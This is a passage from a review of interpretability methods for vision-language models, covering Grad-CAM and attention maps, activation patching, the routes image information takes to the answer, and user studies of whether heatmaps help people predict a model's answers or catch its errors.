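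The strips were four tokens wide, while each square covered only two by two tokens, so the successful swap changed many more tokens. Swapping only the background would have shown its contribution more directly. A test on photographs adds support. Cui and colleagues strengthened the position signal in all image tokens, which corrected 40 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's mistakes on spatial questions and 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Adding random signals instead corrected 10 and 13 per cent. The researchers chose the strength separately for each question to get these figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it on one set of images and tested it on another.

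A faithful map for a spatial question should therefore highlight some empty background, which an overlap score would penalise.

### High-norm tokens and attention sinks

A saliency map can also highlight background patches for reasons unrelated to what they show. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that some Vision Transformers, including a version of CLIP, produce a few background tokens whose vectors have much larger norms (lengths) than the others. These tokens appear to store information about the whole image instead of their own patch. Such a token can influence an answer even though its position in the image is irrelevant to that answer.

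High-norm tokens don't seem to matter much for naming small objects. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiments above, replacing them, about three per image, broke 5.1 per cent of the descriptions and none of the yes-or-no answers. Questions about the whole scene might depend on them more.

Grad-CAM is particularly vulnerable to high-norm tokens. A patch's score is a weighted sum of its activations, so a token with ten times the norm of its neighbour and the same direction scores ten times as high. It can become the brightest spot on the map because of its norm alone. Taking the activations after a normalisation step largely avoids this.

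An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little useful information. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the image is relevant to that head. If a token has a weight of 0.8 but a value vector close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the output, yet it appears as a bright spot in a plot of the raw weights. Gradient-weighted attention should remove such spots.

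*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far attention to a token reflects its importance. Kim and colleagues repeatedly disabled different groups of image tokens and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each token contributed to the answer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with a weighted attention map. This is much higher than Jain and Wallace's results would suggest, and it is the best evidence here in favour of attention maps. Still, many tokens with high attention were unnecessary, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to attention sinks. Only some of the tokens on the object contributed, along with a few in the background.

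However, the heads that attended most to the image were not the ones that contributed most to the answer. In 80 per cent of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect, so disabling heads one at a time revealed little. Other heads can compensate for a disabled one, so Kim and colleagues also disabled heads in groups.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

By a given layer, the image tokens may already have passed the information needed for the answer to other tokens, so studies of how information moves from image to answer help show which layers are worth examining with saliency maps.

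In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) blocked attention between selected tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B, across windows of nine layers and on six types of question. When they stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in the first few layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 60 per cent on average. Around layer 10, it fell again for four of the question types, by about 21 per cent on average. Blocking image patches without the objects the question was about caused most of the first drop, and blocking patches that contained them caused most of the second. Stopping the answer position from attending to the image had little effect, but stopping it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image information moves first to the question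 tokens and from there to the answer.

Experiments in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* suggest that when LLaVA-1.5 names an object, the final token draws information more directly from the object's image tokens. Blocking the final token from attending to those tokens and their neighbours in every layer cut the model's performance to 67 per cent of its original level.

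Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement. They paired images that have different answers to the same question, ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image, and replaced the states of the question tokens in every layer with those from its run on the other. The model should switch to the second image's answer if it gets the answer through the question tokens, but keep the first image's answer if it gets it directly from the image tokens.

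| Task | Answers that followed the question tokens, simple shapes | Answers that followed the question tokens, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The model therefore uses both routes, depending on the task, its wording and the images. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question tokens to name an object.

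Blocking the direct route did not reduce accuracy in naming objects, so knockout alone would have suggested that the model does not use this route, although patching shows that it normally does. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and supplied only the question-token states from the original run, the model still gave the right answer in at least 82 per cent of cases on every task. The question tokens evidently also hold the information. Knockout tests whether the model can still perform the task without a link, while patching between two ordinary images tests whether it uses the information under normal conditions.

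The spare copy also makes it harder to check a heatmap. If blocking the links from a highlighted region leaves the answer unchanged, the map may still be right about what the model used. For questions about relations, the answer no longer depends on the image tokens in the later layers, which fits the finding that image tokens can be removed from LLaVA's later layers without reducing its accuracy.

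The route that image information takes through the model is still partly unclear. Kim and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B named the main object, image information went to the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, not to the words of the question. Keeping only the links from the image to those tokens preserved 97.7 per cent of the score. Salazar and colleagues left such special tokens out of their knockouts, so information could have flowed through those tokens. Their experiments also cover only three tasks, mostly with one-word answers.

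*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied cases in which the image contradicts what a model would expect from its general knowledge. Patching all tokens at one layer, which replaces their states with those from another run, changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers across nine models. This result gives little evidence of where the deciding information was, because the rest of the network received everything it would have had in the other run. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2 per cent of answers, while patching only the image tokens had the full effect in three larger models. At the layer tested, the information that decided these conflicts was still in the image tokens.

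### The right region and the wrong answer

A model can still answer wrongly when a map from the right layer highlights the right region. For *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 pairs of nearly identical images in which they changed an object's colour, moved it or removed it. They asked 12 models to describe the differences. In some failures the attention map missed the changed region, while in others it highlighted that region but the model described it wrongly.

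Lv and colleagues call the second kind of failure post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model overrides the visual evidence with a plausible story. The map doesn't support such a specific diagnosis, because a model that gives the wrong colour for a car may have extracted the wrong colour, or extracted the right one and lost it in a later layer.

Their scores leave the same ambiguity. GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models, detected that a pair differed 92.5 per cent of the time but scored only 58.3 for the faithfulness of its reasoning, a gap Lv and colleagues call "seeing but lying". But detecting a change is much easier than identifying it. The same model scored about 69 for identifying the type of change and 70 for the object involved, so much of the gap is already present in the model's perception.

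The paper gives examples of the mismatch between map and text but no rate. Mann and colleagues give a rough estimate from a sample of 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, where attention was concentrated on the relevant object in about 15. For example, the model might attend only to a chair and still answer "No" when asked whether there was one.

In another example from Mann and colleagues, LLaVA's attention formed three separate clusters on a photograph of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. They conclude that the encoder correctly identified three regions and that the error arose in translating them into a word. That is possible, but as with the two giraffes, separate bright spots on the map don't show that the model counted the objects.

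Patching can help locate an error. Suppose a model says a red car is blue. Researchers could run the model on a version of the photograph with a green car, then copy the car's tokens from that run into the original run at successive layers. If the answer never changes, the model is not using the colour information in those tokens. If it changes to "green", the information does reach the answer, and researchers can next examine how the model processes red.

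### Why visual heads need controls

Averaging attention over hundreds of heads tends to blur the resulting map, so some researchers select "visual heads", which attend strongly to the relevant image region. They use these heads to explain answers and to steer models towards the right part of an image. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) examines how much the choice of heads depends on the selection method.

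One study ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways and kept the top 100 each time. Lists made from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. But when the attention was read from different tokens, such as the question's words instead of the last token of the prompt, the lists shared a median of only 49. When the type of question changed, they shared 55. Two papers can therefore report largely different sets of "visual heads" for the same model.

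Kadir and Sonntag then ran two tests on each set of heads. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, compared with the fall on an unrelated image.

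No set of selected heads steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. The best set scored 0.17, while individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Comparing selected heads with a single random set, as earlier papers on visual heads did, could therefore show a large success or a total failure by chance.

Masking gave a clearer result than steering. Heads that Kadir and Sonntag selected by the attention from the words of prompts such as "Find the truck" scored 0.12 to 0.13. Random heads scored about zero, and the selected heads beat all 250 random sets. The model therefore needs some of the heads that such a ranking finds, although steering their attention works no better than steering that of random heads. The steering was very strong, forcing practically all of a head's image attention into one region, and a gentler push might separate the selected heads from random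 ones.

The same caution applies to attention maps built from selected heads. If a researcher picks heads because they attend to the object, the map will highlight the object. Masking those heads, and comparing the effect with that of masking many random sets of heads from the same layers, would show whether the model's output depends on the selected heads.

### Using a map to choose an intervention

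Interventions are more direct than saliency maps, but they take far more computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that activation patching needs another run of the model for every layer and position. Testing each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens in each of its 32 layers would take 18,432 runs for a single question, while a gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass.

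There is also a mathematical reason to use gradients as a first guess. If $a$ is an activation in the corrupted run and $a^{*}$ its value in the clean run, the effect of patching it on the output score $y$ is approximately

$$y(a^{*})-y(a)\ \approx\ (a^{*}-a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching uses this approximation to estimate the effect of patching many components at once. If we instead start from the clean run and set an activation to zero, the estimated drop in the output is the activation times its gradient, which is exactly the HiResCAM score. A HiResCAM map therefore predicts the effect of zeroing activations, and we can test the prediction by zeroing them and measuring the change in output.

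The approximation fails when the output does not respond linearly. Suppose two patches both show a dog, and the score is $\min(1, u+v)$ with $u=v=1$. The gradient of the score is zero for both patches, so the map is blank. Removing either patch alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing groups of tokens, as Kim and colleagues did, can reveal this redundancy, which cannot be detected with a gradient map or by patching one token at a time.

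Lv and colleagues use maps to guide an intervention while the model is writing. They hide the region that both an attention map and a Token Activation Map rank highly, compare the model's logits with and without it, and raise the logits of words that become less likely when it is hidden. They also make two changes to the model's internal processing. Together, the three changes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score modestly, from 29.5 to 33.7.

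Using a saliency map to choose what to test is much safer than treating it as the explanation. If a heatmap highlights 40 tokens on a hydrant, a researcher can replace them, compare the effect with that of replacing many random sets of 40, and learn in a few dozen runs whether the highlighted tokens affect the answer more. The main danger is that the researcher will test only the highlighted region. In the experiment with coloured squares, testing only the tokens on the squares would have missed the position information in the background. Replacing everything outside the highlighted region as well, and checking whether the answer changes, helps guard against this.

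## Whether saliency maps help people predict and check a model

A researcher with access to a model can test a heatmap by replacing the highlighted tokens. Most people who see a heatmap, such as doctors reading X-rays, can only look at it and decide whether to believe the model's answer. Experimenters test whether the map improves that decision by giving the same task to people with and without the map and comparing how often each group decides correctly.

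### The first user studies

In one of two studies for the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Grad-CAM clearly made the maps more specific to a class, but random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The task also tests whether people can read a map, not whether they can predict what the network will do.

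In the other study, 54 workers compared the reliability of AlexNet and VGG-16. Both networks had given the same correct answer, so only the maps differed. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, and the paper concludes that the maps help people place their trust well. However, most of this effect appeared with guided backpropagation alone, whose maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised. The workers may just have preferred the pictures that VGG-16's architecture produces.

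Many later studies ask participants only for their opinions. For *Grad-CAM++*, 13 people chose between two maps for each of 250 images. The paper treats their choices as a measure of trust, although it asked them to pick the map that best described the object. Gong and colleagues had 12 volunteers rate ten examples, and the average rating was 3.6 out of 5 for the original model and 4.5 for Saliency-R1. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students how much each map made them trust a classification. Such ratings can't reveal misplaced trust, because participants don't have to predict an answer or catch a mistake.

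### Judging whether a classifier is right

The larger experiments with measurable tasks date from 2021 and mostly concern convolutional image classifiers, so they aren't evidence about current vision-language models. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants whether the network ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others the three most similar training images with the same label.

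Grad-CAM barely changed people's accuracy on a deliberately difficult mix of images, a third of them altered to fool the network. Accuracy went from 72.4 to 72.6 per cent on ImageNet photographs and from 61.7 to 60.6 per cent on dog breeds. The similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1 per cent on ImageNet but lowered it to 57.2 per cent on dogs, probably because lay people can't tell closely related breeds apart.

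Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match ordinary ImageNet photographs. People who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those who saw heatmaps did about two to four percentage points better. But one of the heatmap methods marks the most prominent object without using the classifier, so much of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object.

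*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a network's prediction of a bird's species with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, participants would judge 52.6 per cent of them accurately, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

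In another task, people saw four maps, one for each of four candidate species, with the names hidden. The baseline was chance, 25 per cent, because people without maps could only have guessed.

| Question | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which species did the network choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network was wrong, people could still identify its answer about half the time, but they couldn't tell what the right answer was. The maps evidently contained some information about what the network chose but almost none about whether it was wrong.

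### Predicting answers to new images

Predicting what the model will do is a stricter test of understanding. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses the usual term, simulatability. A response counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong, so someone who simply recognises the bird can fail.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for three such tasks and analysed about 30 per condition in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images. The map groups saw maps only while studying, so the maps could not give away the test answers. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions and were unrelated to the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three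 rounds.

| Task | No map | Eye-catching regions | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM's 21-point gain on huskies and wolves is the best result for heatmaps in these experiments. The classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. A viewer who sees the map repeatedly highlight snow instead of the animal can work out the rule. SmoothGrad also helped significantly on this task. On the leaves, SmoothGrad's improvement was significant but Grad-CAM's was not. No method helped with the foxes.

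Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the maps highlight the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three tasks are too few to rule out other explanations, but this explanation also fits the planted-shortcut study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which maps did especially badly on shortcuts without a visible shape.

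Automatic scores did not predict which maps would be useful. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores helped people least. Nguyen and colleagues found that scores based on marked boxes also correlated poorly with people's accuracy, never above 0.22.

### Questions about images

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that answers questions about images, built before transformers became standard. 280 crowd workers predicted either whether the model would answer correctly or what its answer would be. Neither Grad-CAM nor attention maps made a significant difference to their accuracy.

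Feedback did help workers predict the model's behaviour. After seeing the model's actual answers on 50 practice images, they predicted its exact answer 51.1 per cent of the time, up from 21.3 per cent. Their predictions of whether it would be correct improved by 13 points. The model tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and people soon noticed. A heatmap explains the model's answer for one picture, so it is poorly suited to showing that the model would give the same answer for nearly every picture.

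The maps did contain information about failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent when given image features instead of the map. People didn't manage to use that information. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the maps that weren't there.

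*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports a similar failure with attention maps. People's predictions of whether a model would answer correctly were accurate 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% with them. They expected a correct answer whenever the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the model can still be wrong in those cases.

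### More agreement without better judgment

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 55.3 per cent found a benefit, 70.2 per cent found no effect and 29.8 per cent found harm, with some studies reporting more than one outcome. Maps usually helped people judge the AI only when its prediction was wrong, and usually helped them classify images themselves only when its prediction was right. Several studies found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate.

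More agreement can even look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, the AI was right in 75 per cent of cases. With the simplest presentation, participants followed 67.8 per cent of its correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of its wrong advice. With the most detailed one, the figures were 77.4 and 35.4 per cent. The share of good decisions therefore rose:

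$$0.75 \times 67.8 + 0.25 \times 43.8 = 61.8 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.75 \times 77.4 + 0.25 \times 35.4 = 66.9$$

But people had become worse at catching errors. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, the gain would have shrunk from 5.1 points to 0.6, and below about 47 per cent accuracy it would have become a loss. The benefit of a heatmap that makes people agree with a model more often also depends on the model's accuracy, so a user study should report people's decisions separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

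People also like explanations enough to give up accuracy for them. Participants in *HIVE* would prefer a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk settings, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Doctors and heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing saliency maps with a vision-language model in realistic use. Eighty-five doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The advice came with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both or neither. A transformer generated the text, but the maps came from the convolutional image encoder, so the study doesn't test maps of a transformer.

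Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only the map, because they agreed with the AI too readily. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was. Maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their correctness didn't match that of the advice, for example when a clinically correct map accompanied a wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, but a faithful map can also make a mistake more convincing when the model draws the wrong conclusion from the right region.

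Other clinical studies found that saliency maps added little or no benefit beyond the AI's prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the prediction and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31 per cent were changes for the worse. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of breast imaging, the heatmap alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Three of the four radiologists still valued it as a quality check and reported changing their diagnosis when a plausible map accompanied a certainty of 70 to 80 per cent.

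*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM. They read the same 912 images twice, first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images again. A group that read the images twice without maps would have shown how much.

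### Few tests with current vision-language models

Very few user studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether heatmaps of generative vision-language models help people predict a model's behavior or detect its errors. Bilgiç and colleagues showed CLIP heatmaps to 200 people but asked them which class the model was focusing on, much like the first Grad-CAM study. Clinical researchers have also turned to written explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, for example, tests explanations from GPT-4 with 101 radiologists.

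Questions about documents are an encouraging exception. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports that participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's visual explanations, and could often recover the correct answer from the explanations alone. The model produces these explanations as part of answering, so the result doesn't carry over to Grad-CAM. Documents are also an unusually easy case. If a user asks for the total on an invoice and the model marks a number, the user can read that number to check the answer, which isn't possible with a highlight on a fox's ear.

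A written explanation, unlike a heatmap, contains statements that can be checked, and checking them can also help people judge a model's answers. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to judge a model's answer without seeing the image, as blind users do. A second model checked each visual detail in the explanation against the image, and another step measured whether the explanation ruled out other answers. Showing people the combined score made them 11.1 points more accurate at judging the answers.

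### How faithful a map needs to be

A map only has to be plausible to persuade a user, and the user usually can't test it, so maps used for persuasion should meet the strictest standard. The X-ray study suggests that faithfulness alone isn't enough. A faithful map can even make people doubt a correct answer. For example, Shen describes a model that answered correctly from the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had looked at the players. Before showing maps to users, a developer should have evidence that the maps help people reject more wrong answers without also leading them to reject more right ones.

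Developers looking for faults can work with less faithful maps, because they can test what a map suggests. In one failure that Li and colleagues analyse, a model answered "washing" and the map highlighted hair instead of the window. If covering the hair doesn't change the answer, the developer has lost a few minutes on a false lead. A shortcut that never appears on the maps is a greater danger, so maps that look fine are weak evidence that the model has no shortcuts.

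The evidence a scientific paper needs to provide with a saliency map depends on what it claims. If the map is only an illustration, the paper needs to describe fully how it was made. If the paper claims that the model relied on the highlighted region, it also needs an intervention with random controls, on images that weren't chosen for their attractive maps. A plausible map isn't enough to support that claim, since Xing and colleagues' hand-checked sample of 100 questions included wrong answers with plausible maps.

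User studies that measure how well people predict a model's outputs can provide some evidence that its saliency maps are faithful. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study could not have gained 21 points on new images unless the husky and wolf maps contained accurate information about the classifier. This supports the maps as a set, but any single map could still be wrong.
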